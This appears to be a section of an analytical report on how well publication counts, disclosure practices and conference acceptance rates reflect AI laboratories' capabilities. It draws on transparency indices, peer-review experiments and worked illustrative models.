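These motives act on the publication share, the $s$ in the earlier formula for a company's paper count. To isolate the effect, assume that every submitted paper gets accepted and that databases credit every paper correctly. The count is then just

$$N = s \times R$$

where $R$ is the number of significant research results. The numbers that follow are an illustration, not estimates for real companies.

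Laboratory A produces 100 significant results in a year and publishes 60% of them, which makes 60 papers. Laboratory B produces 200 and publishes 20%, which makes 40. B did twice as much research but ranks second. How secretive B has to be before this happens is easy to work out:

| B's publication share | B's papers | A's papers | Ahead in the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 120 | 60 | B |
| 40% | 80 | 60 | B |
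| 30% | 60 | 60 | tie |
| 20% | 40 | 60 | A |

Some extra secrecy at the better laboratory does no damage to the ranking. B can publish a smaller share than A and still come first, as long as its share is more than half of A's, because it has twice the research. For the general case, let $\varepsilon$ be the approximate percentage change in $s$ that goes with a 1% rise in $R$. Then

$$\frac{d\ln N}{d\ln R} = 1 + \varepsilon$$

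The count rises with research when $\varepsilon$ is above −1 and falls when $\varepsilon$ is below −1. At −1, every laboratory has the same count, however much research it does. From A to B, $\varepsilon$ is $\ln(1/3)/\ln 2$, or about −1.6.

The share of results published could fall that steeply if the leading laboratory has much more to lose from being copied. Suppose that publishing any result brings a laboratory a benefit of $b$, in recruiting and reputation, and that the harm from rivals copying it varies evenly between 0 and some maximum $L$. The laboratory publishes whenever the benefit is larger than the harm, so the share it publishes is $s = b/L$, provided $L$ is at least $b$. With $b = 6$, A's share of 60% corresponds to a maximum harm of 10, and B's share of 20% to a maximum harm of 30. B has twice A's research, so the two laboratories would have tied if B's maximum harm had been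 only twice A's instead of three times. Under these assumptions, the laboratory with more research has the lower count whenever the potential harm from copying grows faster than the amount of research. That could easily happen in a close race, where a short lead is worth a lot of money, but a leader that also gained more from each paper might keep publishing.

If a laboratory doubles its research from 100 results one year to 200 in another, but cuts the share it publishes from 60% to 20%, its count falls by a third, from 60 papers to 40. The count would fall just as much if the laboratory still published 60% but its research shrank to about 67 results. An analyst who has only the counts can't tell rapid progress from decline, and would need something like the spending data that Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi used.

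If the publication share has nothing to do with research, the errors are random and the count is less misleading. Taking logarithms gives $\ln N = \ln R + \ln s$, and the correlation between the logarithms of papers and research is

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_R}{\sqrt{\sigma_R^2 + \sigma_s^2}}$$

where $\sigma_R$ and $\sigma_s$ are the spreads, in standard deviations, of $\ln R$ and $\ln s$. When the two spreads are equal, the correlation is 0.71. If the logarithms follow bell curves, the laboratory with more papers then has more research in about 75% of random pairs, which may be good enough for a first look at a large group of companies. Range restriction weakens the result among the leaders here too: if $\sigma_R$ is only a quarter of $\sigma_s$, the correlation drops to 0.24.

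### Papers that have little to do with the frontier

So far every paper in the model has reported significant research. Large companies also publish a great deal that has little bearing on their best AI system, such as work on computer chips, advertising auctions or medical scans. Let $U$ be the number of these papers:

$$N = sR + U$$

Suppose that A belongs to a large technology company with 400 such papers a year, and B is a smaller company with 20. A's total becomes 460 and B's becomes 60. Secrecy hardly affects this ranking, because if both laboratories published everything, A would have 500 papers and B 220, and B would still be far behind despite having twice the research.

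The extra papers also hide changes over time. If A stopped publishing its significant research, its total would fall 13%, from 460 to 400, a drop that a reorganisation or a quiet year could also cause. The same decision at B would cut its total by two thirds. An official watching for a sudden drop in publications would therefore be much more likely to notice such a decision at a small laboratory than at a large company.

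Filtering papers by subject helps somewhat. In *I, Google*, Yue (2023) studied 3,965 AI researchers who worked for a university and a company at the same time, and compared the papers each person wrote with their university team and their company team. The company papers were more often about engineering or language processing and less often about medicine, biochemistry or physics. Companies steer research towards their commercial interests, but a large company has many of them. A paper on making a translation app run faster on a phone would pass a filter for language processing without revealing much about the company's strongest model.

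### The same question in health care

Health start-ups offer a partial test of this reasoning. In 2014 the Stanford researcher John Ioannidis, who later led the 2026 study of AI start-ups, wrote an article about companies that announce medical breakthroughs without publishing them. His example was Theranos, a blood-testing company that had no peer-reviewed papers and later turned out to be a fraud. Cristea, Cahan and Ioannidis (2019) followed up with *Stealth research*, a study of 47 health start-ups that had been valued at $1 billion or more. Eighteen were still private, and 29 had "exited" by going public or being bought by another company.

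The team searched a medical database for each company's papers and counted those with at least 50 citations as highly cited. MedCity News reported in *Health unicorns’ valuations often outweigh their body of peer-reviewed research, study finds* that the private companies had 425 papers, 34 of them highly cited, and the exited companies had 413, 47 of them highly cited. Healthcare Dive noted that two companies, 23andMe and Adaptive Biotechnologies, had written nearly half of the 425, while three others had none. Muoio reports in *Most digital health unicorns lack peer-reviewed research data* that the team found no significant correlation between a company's valuation and its publications.

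Finding no correlation in a sample this small is weak evidence that none exists. With 47 companies, a correlation has to be above about 0.29 to pass the usual test of significance, and with 18 it has to be above about 0.47, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship. Every company in the sample had also reached a $1 billion valuation, which creates the range restriction problem again because there were no lower-valued start-ups for comparison. Some of the companies also had little science to report. Oscar Health sells insurance and Zocdoc books doctors' appointments, so their short publication lists probably aren't evidence of secrecy.

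*Voice is the New Blood*, a later paper on health start-ups that analyse voice recordings, overstates the study's finding when it cites it as showing that publishing does not affect a company's valuation at all. Larger studies have found that it may. Rotolo and colleagues cite several in which companies that published more had higher market values. Arora, Belenzon and Sheer found the same among their listed manufacturers, though the relationship was weaker where rivals used the research.

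The individual cases are more informative than the correlation about companies that don't publish. Enobia had no papers when Alexion agreed in 2011 to buy it for up to $1.08 billion, and American regulators later approved its drug for a rare bone disease. On publications alone, Enobia looked the same as Theranos. The disclosure models predict this mix of strong and weak companies among those that don't publish, but two cases can't show how common it is.

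Investors had other ways to tell such companies apart. Robert Nelsen of the investment firm ARCH told MedCity News, for *What's behind sky-high valuations of biopharma startups?* (2019), that start-ups should keep their work from the public for as long as possible but not from their investors. He said ARCH turned down Theranos partly because Theranos had kept its work from the firm. If investors generally see good private data, a high valuation can be accurate even when the company has published nothing, and the missing correlation between valuations and papers would count against papers as a guide to quality. Ioannidis takes nearly the opposite view, that valuations without published science may rest on marketing and reputation. In that case, the correlation could be missing because the valuations are inaccurate, rather than because papers are a poor guide.

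The study can't show which of these readings is right because it had no independent measure of how well the companies' products worked. A valuation also depends on expected sales, competition and how much money investors have to spend, so it is not a substitute for a measure of capability. The comparison with AI is also limited because health companies generally have more reason to publish than AI laboratories and less to lose by it. They need published evidence to persuade doctors, and they can often patent what they sell.

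## What frontier labs have published and withheld

AI companies have explained some of their secrecy in policy statements and in the technical reports they issue with new models. (A company publishes a technical report itself, without peer review, to describe a model or method.) The record leaves little doubt that companies withhold or delay research because rivals could use it or because it would harm the company, a practice called strategic non-publication. It is much harder to tell how much this has reduced any company's paper count.

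### From the transformer to GPT-4

In June 2017, eight researchers working at Google posted a paper called *Attention Is All You Need*. It introduced the transformer, a neural network that learns how the words in a text relate to one another and can process them all at once during training. A year later, OpenAI released its first GPT model (the T stands for "transformer"), and in late 2022 it released ChatGPT, before Google had released a competing chatbot. The paper has become the standard example of how a company can lose an advantage by publishing its research. Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* quotes a current Google DeepMind researcher who could not imagine the company releasing the paper now.

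The example is not clear-cut, because Google also used transformers, in its search engine and later in its Gemini models, and benefited from improvements that outsiders published. "Attention Is All You Need" was mainly about machine translation, so a review that blocked only work of obvious commercial value might well have approved it. A six-month delay wouldn't have helped much either, since the paper would still have come out in December 2017, half a year before the first GPT. A count of Google's 2017 papers gives it the same weight as any other.

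OpenAI said in its 2018 charter that safety and security concerns would probably reduce its publishing, and that sharing safety and policy research would become more important. It was still fairly open in 2020, when the GPT-3 paper gave the model's size (175 billion parameters, the values adjusted during training) and the mix of texts in its training data. The GPT-4 technical report of March 2023 called the model a transformer but left out its size, further details of its architecture, the hardware, the computing power, the make-up of the data and the training method. OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons.

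"GPT-4 Technical Report" lists many test results and shows that OpenAI predicted part of GPT-4's performance from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. The details it withheld therefore hindered rivals trying to copy GPT-4 much more than anyone trying to judge its capability. A paper count doesn't reflect the drop in disclosure from GPT-3 to GPT-4, because the GPT-3 paper and the GPT-4 report each count as one document.

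Other companies now leave out the same details. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models helps run an annual index of how much AI developers disclose. In the latest edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), OpenAI, Google, Amazon, Mistral, Midjourney and xAI earned no points for basic information about their models, such as size and architecture.

### Policies at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

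Anthropic has the most explicit publication policy. In March 2023 it said that it publishes safety research but generally doesn't publish research on making AI systems more capable, because it doesn't want to speed up progress. It also disclosed that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose not to release it then. Someone following Anthropic's papers in 2022 would have seen safety research and little sign of a strong product.

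Safety research overlaps with research that improves products. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) note in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* that applied alignment work (getting models to behave as people intend) helped make Anthropic's and OpenAI's products prominent. Training on human feedback, for example, began as alignment research and then made chatbots useful enough to sell. A company that publishes only safety work may still reveal something valuable to rivals.

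The evidence about Google DeepMind comes mainly from its current and former researchers. The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) says that the Financial Times cited seven of them in April 2025 when it reported that the laboratory had made publishing harder. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that managers held some papers back for up to six months and blocked others entirely, including papers with sensitive information about Gemini. The company replied that it still shares a lot of research but acknowledged that its policy had changed. That admission matters because the researchers were anonymous and the articles about their claims all rely on the same Financial Times report.

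Google DeepMind restricted publication for reasons besides protecting secrets. According to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers said the company also held back work showing that its own models performed worse, and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. ITdaily explains that managers did not want to look hostile to competitors. A weaker lab could withhold research for the same reasons.

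Google has also been late to document its products. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but took three weeks to publish a six-page model card, a short account of how it built and tested the model. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) points out that Google had promised at an international summit to report its models' capabilities and risk assessments publicly.

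### Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers

Meta used to be the obvious exception to labs withholding technical details. It let anyone download its Llama models, and its 2024 report on Llama 3 gave the size of the largest model (405 billion parameters), the amount of training text and the computing power. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) notes that Meta then released Llama 4 in 2025 without a technical report. The missing report would lower Meta's paper count by one out of thousands, too small a change to notice.

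xAI had less openness to give up. It released the weights of its first Grok model in 2024, meaning the file of trained parameters, with only a brief description of the model. Stanford HAI found that by late 2025 it disclosed nothing about its training data, its models' risks or how it reduced them. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires developers to post summaries of their training data. AlgeriaTech's *The Most Capable Models Are Now the Most Opaque* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google posted theirs by the deadline, while xAI challenged the law in court, partly to protect trade secrets.

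Chinese developers have published far more about their methods. DeepSeek's December 2024 report on its V3 model gave the total parameter count (671 billion), the fraction used for each token, the amount of training text and the number of GPU hours. A month later, DeepSeek explained how it had trained its R1 model to reason, while OpenAI was keeping secret the equivalent method for its own reasoning model. Alibaba also publishes technical reports with its Qwen models and releases many of their weights.

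Even these companies disclose much more about their methods than about their data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable models with downloadable weights and found that none came with a full recipe for its training data. Mozilla also noted that the top four models on the Artificial Analysis index in September 2026 were closed and the next four were open. This is consistent with companies sharing less as they approach the lead, but it concerns weights rather than papers. Capability also doesn't fully explain how much companies disclose, since xAI disclosed less than OpenAI while having a weaker model.

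### Transparency scores

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators covering the resources behind a company's flagship model, the model itself, and its use and effects after release. The indicators therefore measure disclosure about a product, not a laboratory's publication share. The table shows the index's scores, several of them as listed in Aigazine's *IBM hits 95 on AI transparency index while industry average drops*, and the models given in Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025).

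| Company | Model scored | Score in 2025 | Change since 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | 95 | up |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | 72 | up |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | 66 | down by less than 10 |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | 46 | −5 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | 41 | −6 |
| Amazon | Nova Premier | 39 | −2 |
| OpenAI | o3 | 35 | −14 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | 32 | new |
| Meta | Llama 4 | 31 | −29 |
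| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | 26 | new |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3 | 18 | −37 |
| Midjourney | Midjourney V7 | 14 | new |
| xAI | Grok 3 | 14 | new |

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, partly because Wan and colleagues changed the indicators and made several of them stricter. The differences between companies are better evidence, because every company faced the same new indicators. Meta lost 29 points and Amazon only two, although both wrote their own disclosure reports for the index. Mistral's fall is harder to interpret because it wrote its own report in 2024 but not in 2025, and companies that take part tend to score considerably higher. Anthropic also stopped writing its own report, but it lost only five points.

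DeepSeek describes its methods in great detail but scored only 32, because many indicators concern matters that its technical reports barely cover, such as where the data came from, how people use the model and what effects it has. An engineer at a rival company would probably still learn more from DeepSeek's reports than from those of some companies with higher scores.

Among the developers nearest the frontier, those with more capable models tended to disclose more, contrary to AlgeriaTech's headline that the most capable models are the most opaque. This is a rough check, based on the seven companies in the index that also had a mid-2026 ECI score: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. Spearman's rank correlation between their transparency and capability rankings is about +0.8. Adding IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, and assuming that all three rank below xAI in capability,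 changes it to between −0.3 and −0.4. The sign therefore depends on the choice of companies, as it did for paper counts.

### Industry's share of conference papers

For *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) collected all 56,800 main-track papers from five leading AI conferences between 2014 and 2024. They used a language model to check whether each paper had at least one author from a company. The model was right about affiliation for 96% of a random sample of 160 papers that they labelled by hand.

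The industry share of empirical papers rose from 2014, peaked between 2018 and 2021 and then fell noticeably. Coakley and colleagues plot the yearly shares as a curve without printing the values. They interpret the fall as a decline in the number of industry papers, but their curve shows percentages, and the total grew enormously over the same years. The share had to fall a long way before the number of industry papers would fall at all:

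| If the share peaked in | Papers that year | Papers in 2024 | Fall in share that keeps the number constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 3,620 | 12,026 | 70% |
| 2019 | 4,695 | 12,026 | 61% |
| 2020 | 5,921 | 12,026 | 51% |
| 2021 | 6,616 | 12,026 | 45% |

For example, if companies had contributed to 30% of papers in 2021 and 20% in 2024, their share would have dropped by a third while their number of papers rose from about 1,985 to about 2,405. (The percentages are invented, and the calculation ignores the small fraction of theoretical papers that the curve leaves out.) A falling share could simply mean that universities increased their output faster than companies did.

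The industry category also includes every company with a paper at these conferences, from chipmakers to banks, so a frontier lab could halve its output without visibly changing the category's trend. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) tracked company funding rather than authors' employers at ten conferences and found that the share of papers with such funding grew strongly from less than 2% in 2015. Its data end in 2022, too early to confirm or contradict the later fall in the share of papers with company authors.

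The conference data suggest that companies may have changed what they publish. From 2018 onwards, industry papers more often beat university papers on measures of documentation, such as whether they shared their data or described their hardware. Coakley and colleagues suggest that the papers companies still publish may be essentially academic research, with code and data that no longer give the company an advantage. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. Over the whole period, industry papers came out ahead in 200 comparisons and academic papers in 177, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

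### Papers by company and topic

Strauss and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, dating from January 2020 to March 2025. They used fractional counting, dividing the credit for a joint paper among organizations by their share of its authors. By this measure, Google DeepMind (including the rest of Google) had 969 papers, Microsoft 369, OpenAI 64, Meta 64 and Anthropic 62.

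Google's total is about 185 papers a year on generative AI alone, which supports its claim that it still shares a lot of research. If anything, the counts understate the gap between Google and the two smaller laboratories, because Strauss and colleagues included every research post on OpenAI's and Anthropic's websites but only those Google papers that mentioned a term such as "language model" in the title or abstract. Meta's figure is much less reliable because Strauss and colleagues did not collect papers from its website.

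Output fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. This is the best quantitative sign that a frontier lab has been publishing less, but output also fell notably at Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington. The three universities are unlikely to have really cut back then, because research on language models was booming and the five conferences that Coakley and colleagues studied accepted 36% more papers in 2024 than in 2023. Incomplete records for the most recent year probably explain part of the fall everywhere, leaving a smaller drop that is specific to Google DeepMind.

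Even that drop could have resulted from either deliberate withholding or Google DeepMind's change from a research laboratory into the organization that builds Gemini. Strauss and colleagues mention both possibilities. ITdaily reports that after the 2023 merger with Google Brain, teams working on Gemini products had more access to resources than research teams. If scientists moved from writing papers to improving a product, fewer papers would appear even under the old publishing rules.

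Strauss and colleagues found company safety research increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release. Companies gave less attention to bias, which had become mainly a university subject. Companies and universities differed most on possible harms to users. The universities had a little over twice as many papers as the companies overall, but about six times as many on medical uses and more than six times as many on misinformation. Companies had only six papers on behavioural risks such as persuasion, again counted fractionally.

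These figures show companies avoiding subjects that could embarrass them or expose them to lawsuits. They are weaker evidence of whether companies have stopped publishing research that rivals could copy, because the categories don't separate commercially sensitive papers from harmless ones. Only about 16% of the companies' papers were about safety and reliability, compared with 12% of the universities' papers.

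### Fewer papers, later papers or different papers

A paper count can confuse three kinds of change. A company may publish fewer papers, publish them later, or replace commercially sensitive papers with safer ones. Suppose a laboratory normally publishes 200 papers a year, 60 of which rivals would find useful, and introduces a new rule in January:

| New rule | Papers before | First year | Second year |
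|---|---|---|---|
| Delay the 60 by six months | 200 | 170 | 200 |
| Block 30 of the 60 | 200 | 170 | 170 |
| Block all 60 | 200 | 140 | 140 |
| Replace the 60 with harmless papers | 200 | 200 | 200 |

After one year, the delay and the blocking of 30 papers produce the same count. After two years, the counts differ. Replacing all the useful papers never changes the total, so an outsider would have to read the papers, or at least sort them by how useful they are to competitors, to notice.

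The data on Google DeepMind cover only one such year-to-year change, from 2023 to 2024, so they can't show whether papers were delayed or permanently blocked. In the long run, an embargo affects how old the published information is more than how many papers appear. No model since GPT-4 has led the ECI for as long as six months, so a company could take the lead and lose it again before a paper under a six-month embargo appeared.

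For the individual laboratories, the evidence supports these judgements:

| Laboratory | Fewer papers | Later papers | Safer topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Probably, in generative AI | Yes, by up to six months for some papers | Likely, because review targets Gemini research |
| OpenAI | No clear fall, but less detail in reports since 2023 | No evidence | Expected in its 2018 charter, but not measured |
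| Anthropic | No clear fall from a low level | No evidence | Yes, as stated policy |
| Meta | A missing technical report, but no reliable count | No evidence | No evidence |
| xAI | Never published much | No evidence | No evidence |
| DeepSeek and Alibaba | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence |

There is evidence of all three changes only at Google DeepMind, which still publishes far more than OpenAI or Anthropic, so its new rules have barely changed the ranking by paper count. OpenAI and Anthropic were already near the bottom of that ranking. An official watching for a sudden drop in their papers as a sign of progress would have seen very little when they took the lead in 2026.

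## What conference acceptance measures

A company's conference acceptance rate is a poor guide to the capability of its AI systems. Reviewers are independent experts who reject most submissions, but they judge papers rather than AI systems. The rate also depends a good deal on luck and on which papers the company submits.

### How a paper gets accepted

NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR follow roughly the same procedure. Authors submit a paper anonymously, and usually three or four reviewers score it. The authors reply, and the reviewers discuss the paper and may change their scores. An area chair, a researcher responsible for a batch of submissions, then recommends accepting or rejecting it. Very high or low scores settle most cases, so the area chair's judgement matters most for papers with scores in between. *Bias at the Borderline* (Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki, 2026) classed 10,416 of 27,142 ICLR submissions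 from 2019 to 2025 as borderline.

To calculate an organization's acceptance rate, an analyst needs its rejected submissions too. NeurIPS keeps those private unless the authors agree to release them. ICLR publishes them and, according to its 2027 policies, reveals the authors' names once reviewing ends.

Even with ICLR's data, an analyst has to decide what counts as a submission. ICLR (2026) reported 19,525 valid submissions for that year's conference and 5,355 acceptances, a rate of 27.4%. But authors withdrew 5,042 papers, and the conference rejected another 779 for breaking its rules. Among the 13,763 papers that received a decision, the acceptance rate was 38.9%. A company that withdrew its papers after poor reviews would have a much higher acceptance rate if withdrawn papers were excluded.

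A company can also raise its acceptance rate by submitting only the papers most likely to be accepted. Suppose it has 40 finished papers, of which ten have a 60% chance of acceptance and thirty have a 20% chance. If it submits all 40, it can expect 12 acceptances, a rate of 30%. If it submits only the ten with the better chance, it can expect six, a rate of 60%, although its research is the same.

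Researchers could use ICLR's records to calculate acceptance rates for several companies and compare them with the capability of each company's models. No published study appears to have done so. The closest research is on whether reviewers and area chairs favor some institutions.

### Do well-known institutions have an advantage?

Reviewers aren't supposed to know who wrote a paper, but authors may post it online under their names before the decision. In *An Open Review of OpenReview*, Tran, Valtchanov and colleagues (2020) studied ICLR from 2017 to 2020 and found that area chairs were more likely to accept papers from the ten top-ranked universities than other papers with the same scores. The advantage was equivalent to an extra 0.15 points on the average reviewer score, and most of it came from Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Cornell.

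They also tested three large companies:

| Company | Papers | Effect at equal scores, in reviewer points | $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google and DeepMind | 303 | +0.007 | 0.93 |
| Facebook | 110 | +0.07 | 0.63 |
| Microsoft | 92 | −0.50 | 0.003 |

Google and DeepMind employed 26 of the 115 area chairs in 2020, so it is reassuring that their papers had no detectable advantage. Microsoft's half-point penalty would reduce a 50% chance of acceptance to about 23%, based on the link between scores and decisions in a related model by Tran and colleagues. They did not explain the penalty, and with 92 papers and many institutions tested, it may be due to chance.

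Ibrahim and colleagues found a smaller effect in more recent data. Among borderline papers with equal scores, those without an author from a top-25 computer-science institution had an acceptance rate 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points lower. Nearly all of the gap came from papers that had appeared online before the decision. The gap was 3.4 points for those papers and 0.2 points for the rest. This suggests that some area chairs recognised the authors, though authors who post early may also differ in other ways.

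The gap doesn't prove that area chairs were unfair, because they read the papers and may notice strengths that the scores miss. If they had held less prestigious authors to a higher standard, those authors' accepted papers should have been better than others with the same scores. Ibrahim and colleagues found no sign of this in citations or measures of novelty. Their analysis found fewer citations for papers by less prestigious authors, but citation counts can't settle whether those papers were better because fame attracts citations too.

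The gap was 2.8 points at ICLR 2026, an unusual year because someone released the identities of authors and reviewers for many submissions during the discussion period. The conference reset the scores and assigned new area chairs, some of whom may have known whose papers they were judging.

However, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Association between author metadata and acceptance*, compared similar borderline papers submitted to ICLR from 2017 to 2022 and found, under an added assumption, that area chairs favoured papers from high-ranking institutions less than those from other institutions. Any bias is probably too small to matter much for a company ranking. Even the 2.8-point gap, which applied to about 40% of the papers with decisions, would change an overall acceptance rate by only about one point.

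### Two committees for the same papers

Luck has a much bigger effect. NeurIPS measured it twice by having two committees independently review the same submissions, about a tenth of the total each time. Cortes and Lawrence ran the 2014 experiment as the conference's programme chairs and described it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues reported on the larger 2021 experiment in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023).

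| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.4% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

Different reviewers would therefore have rejected about half of the accepted papers. The disagreement rate is lower mainly because both committees rejected most papers. If each committee accepted a fraction $p$ of papers at random, they would disagree on $2p(1-p)$ of them, which is 35.1% at the 2021 acceptance rate of 22.7%. The real committees disagreed less often than that, but not by a wide margin.

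The 2021 figure also counts 118 papers as agreements because their authors withdrew them after seeing the reviews. Without those papers, the committees disagreed on 203 of 764, or 26.6%. But some disagreements were over papers that an area chair had marked as close calls, and counting those as agreements lowers the original 23.0% to 16.0%.

In the experiment, counting only the papers singled out for talks and other special attention made the measure noisier. One committee chose 29 such papers and the other chose 25, but only three were on both lists.

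It is unclear whether reviewing has become more random since then. Tran and colleagues estimated by simulation that an accepted ICLR paper's chance of being accepted again fell from 75% in 2017 to 66% in 2020. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, simulated pairs of committees using 134,912 ICLR reviews from 2017 to 2025. The committees disagreed on 20% to 25% of papers, with no robust trend over time. Huang's method underestimated the disagreement in the 2021 experiment, so the true level at ICLR may be somewhat higher.

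### How much of a company's rate is luck

These errors partly cancel out when a company submits many papers. Take two equally good laboratories, each of whose papers has a 25% chance of acceptance. If each laboratory submits $n$ papers in a year, the standard deviation of the gap between their acceptance rates is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.25 \times 0.75}{n}}$$

| Submissions from each laboratory | Standard deviation of the gap | Range containing about 95% of gaps | Chance of a gap of at least 10 points |
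|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.7 points | up to 27 points either way | 58% |
| 200 | 4.3 points | up to 8.5 points either way | 2% |

If two equally good laboratories each submit 20 papers a year, one will have an acceptance rate at least ten percentage points higher than the other's in most years. A result of 35% against 25% means seven accepted papers instead of five.

Part of this variation comes from the papers, since even a good laboratory has better and worse years. The NeurIPS experiment can be used to estimate how much would remain if the papers were identical. If two committees judge the same 20 papers and disagree on 23% of them, the standard deviation of the gap between their acceptance rates is $\sqrt{0.23/20}$, or 10.7 percentage points. A small laboratory's rate could therefore change by ten points only because different people read its papers.

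Small numbers of submissions also make real differences hard to detect. An analyst would need about 325 submissions from each of two laboratories to have an 80% chance of showing that one with a true acceptance rate of 35% is better than one with 25%. The 2023 dataset lists only 163 OpenAI papers in total. Acceptance rates are therefore most reliable for companies that publish heavily, such as Google and Microsoft, and least reliable for the small laboratories that have recently led in capability.

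### Review scores and later citations

Reviewers could agree with each other and still be wrong, for example if they all favoured papers with long reference lists. Cortes and Lawrence therefore checked whether the 2014 scores predicted later citations. For the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between scores and citations after about seven years was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. For 680 rejected papers they traced, it was 0.22. Reviewers could recognise weak papers to some extent, but they could not tell which accepted papers would be influential.

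Range restriction probably explains some of this, because the accepted papers all had fairly high scores. But the conference also made some serious mistakes, and the most-cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted papers. Tran and colleagues found a similar pattern at ICLR 2020, where the rank correlation between scores and citation rates was 0.46 for all submissions but only 0.17 among ordinary accepted papers. They attributed much of the overall correlation to the publicity that accepted papers receive.

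Cortes and Lawrence estimated that, after correcting for harsh and lenient reviewers, about half the variation in reviewers' scores came from personal opinions that the paper's other reviewers did not share. They warned against judging individual researchers by their papers at top conferences, and noted that companies had started doing this in performance reviews. A ranking of companies by acceptances has less random error because it covers more papers, but averaging doesn't correct for opinions that most reviewers share.

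### More papers and more AI-written text

Accepted papers are much more common than they used to be. Coakley and colleagues report that five leading AI conferences published 1,206 papers in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024, though the growth is slightly exaggerated because one of the five, IJCAI, did not take place in 2014. A company with 60 papers in both years would have gone from 5% of the total to 0.5%, so industry's falling share does not necessarily mean it is publishing fewer papers.

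Submissions have grown even faster recently. The NeurIPS main track received 21,575 submissions in 2025 and accepted 24.5% of them, according to the conference's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). ICLR received 11,603 submissions in 2025 and 19,525 in 2026. STOC, a leading conference on theoretical computer science, puts the figure for ICLR 2027 at 60,000.

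A company's acceptance rate can change because of what everyone else submits. A paper that reviewers would rank 6,000th out of 20,000 is in the top 30%, so it would be rejected by a conference that accepts 25%. If 40,000 weaker papers are also submitted and the conference still accepts 25%, the same paper is in the top 10% and is accepted.

AI tools probably explain much of the recent growth, and their use in writing has clearly increased. NeurIPS ran an AI-text detector on submissions to two of its smaller tracks. In the track for position papers, which argue for a view, the share of submissions with at least 90% of their text flagged rose from 11.9% in 2025 to 42.7% in 2026. In the track for datasets and evaluations, it rose from 0.8% to 9.3%. The position-paper chairs required humans to write the papers and rejected 178 submissions, or 18.4%, for breaking that rule.

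Some submissions have obvious problems, though AI-written text doesn't mean that the research is bad. ICLR found that many 2026 submissions cited nonexistent papers, and rejected those where human checks confirmed it. ICLR (2025) also described possible cases of authors submitting several slightly different versions of one paper. *Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs* (Shah, 2026) collects 20 submissions to ICLR 2027 that called their own results placeholders or left results blank. Shah cautions that this doesn't show whether AI wrote them.

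Reviewers use AI as well. Huang cites an estimate that AI had substantially altered about 10.6% of the text in ICLR 2024 reviews, and AI CERTs reports that about 21% of ICLR 2026 reviews were fully AI-generated. *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025) sets out two rules for reviewers, one banning AI and the other allowing limited use. *ICML 2026 Tightens Rules After LLM Policy Fails* (Voss, 2026) describes a study of 24,661 submissions, which found that scores under the two rules differed by 0.002 points. Either AI help made little difference to the average score or many reviewers ignored the rules.

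### Limits on submissions

Conferences have started to limit submissions. For 2027, STOC allows each author at most five papers, makes submissions public under the authors' names and requires a video in which an author explains the work. It permits AI tools if authors disclose any substantial use. Even with these rules, STOC's public list has 1,665 papers, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years.

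ICLR 2027 lets each author submit up to 20 papers, but only one if nobody on the author's team is qualified to review. If authors exceed their quota, ICLR rejects the excess papers at random. Fewer than 0.2% of authors submitted more than 20 papers in 2026, so the general limit should barely affect most companies. A limit of five would matter more to a laboratory whose senior researchers put their names on many papers. The laboratory's paper count would depend partly on how it shared out authorship.

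### Novelty and engineering

Better reviewing would make acceptance a more reliable measure of research, but reviewers would still not be rewarding the qualities that make a model strong. ICLR asks them to judge whether a paper's claims are correct and whether its findings are "new, unexpected, and important". But building a leading model often means applying known methods with more computing power, cleaner data and fewer errors.

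Suppose engineers make ten improvements to a training system, each of which speeds it up by 3%. Together they make it about 34% faster, because $1.03^{10} \approx 1.34$. That is a large gain on an expensive training run, but reviewers would probably find any one of the ten too minor to publish. They could still accept a clever new method tested only on small models, even if it later failed on large ones.

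Novelty and capability sometimes go together, as they did with the transformer. Conferences can also change what they reward. Voss reports that NeurIPS 2026 asked reviewers to assess novelty according to the type of contribution, so that work on infrastructure and negative results would be judged more fairly. This should help engineering papers that companies submit, but leading companies now tend to keep details of how they train their best models secret.

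## How papers are credited to companies

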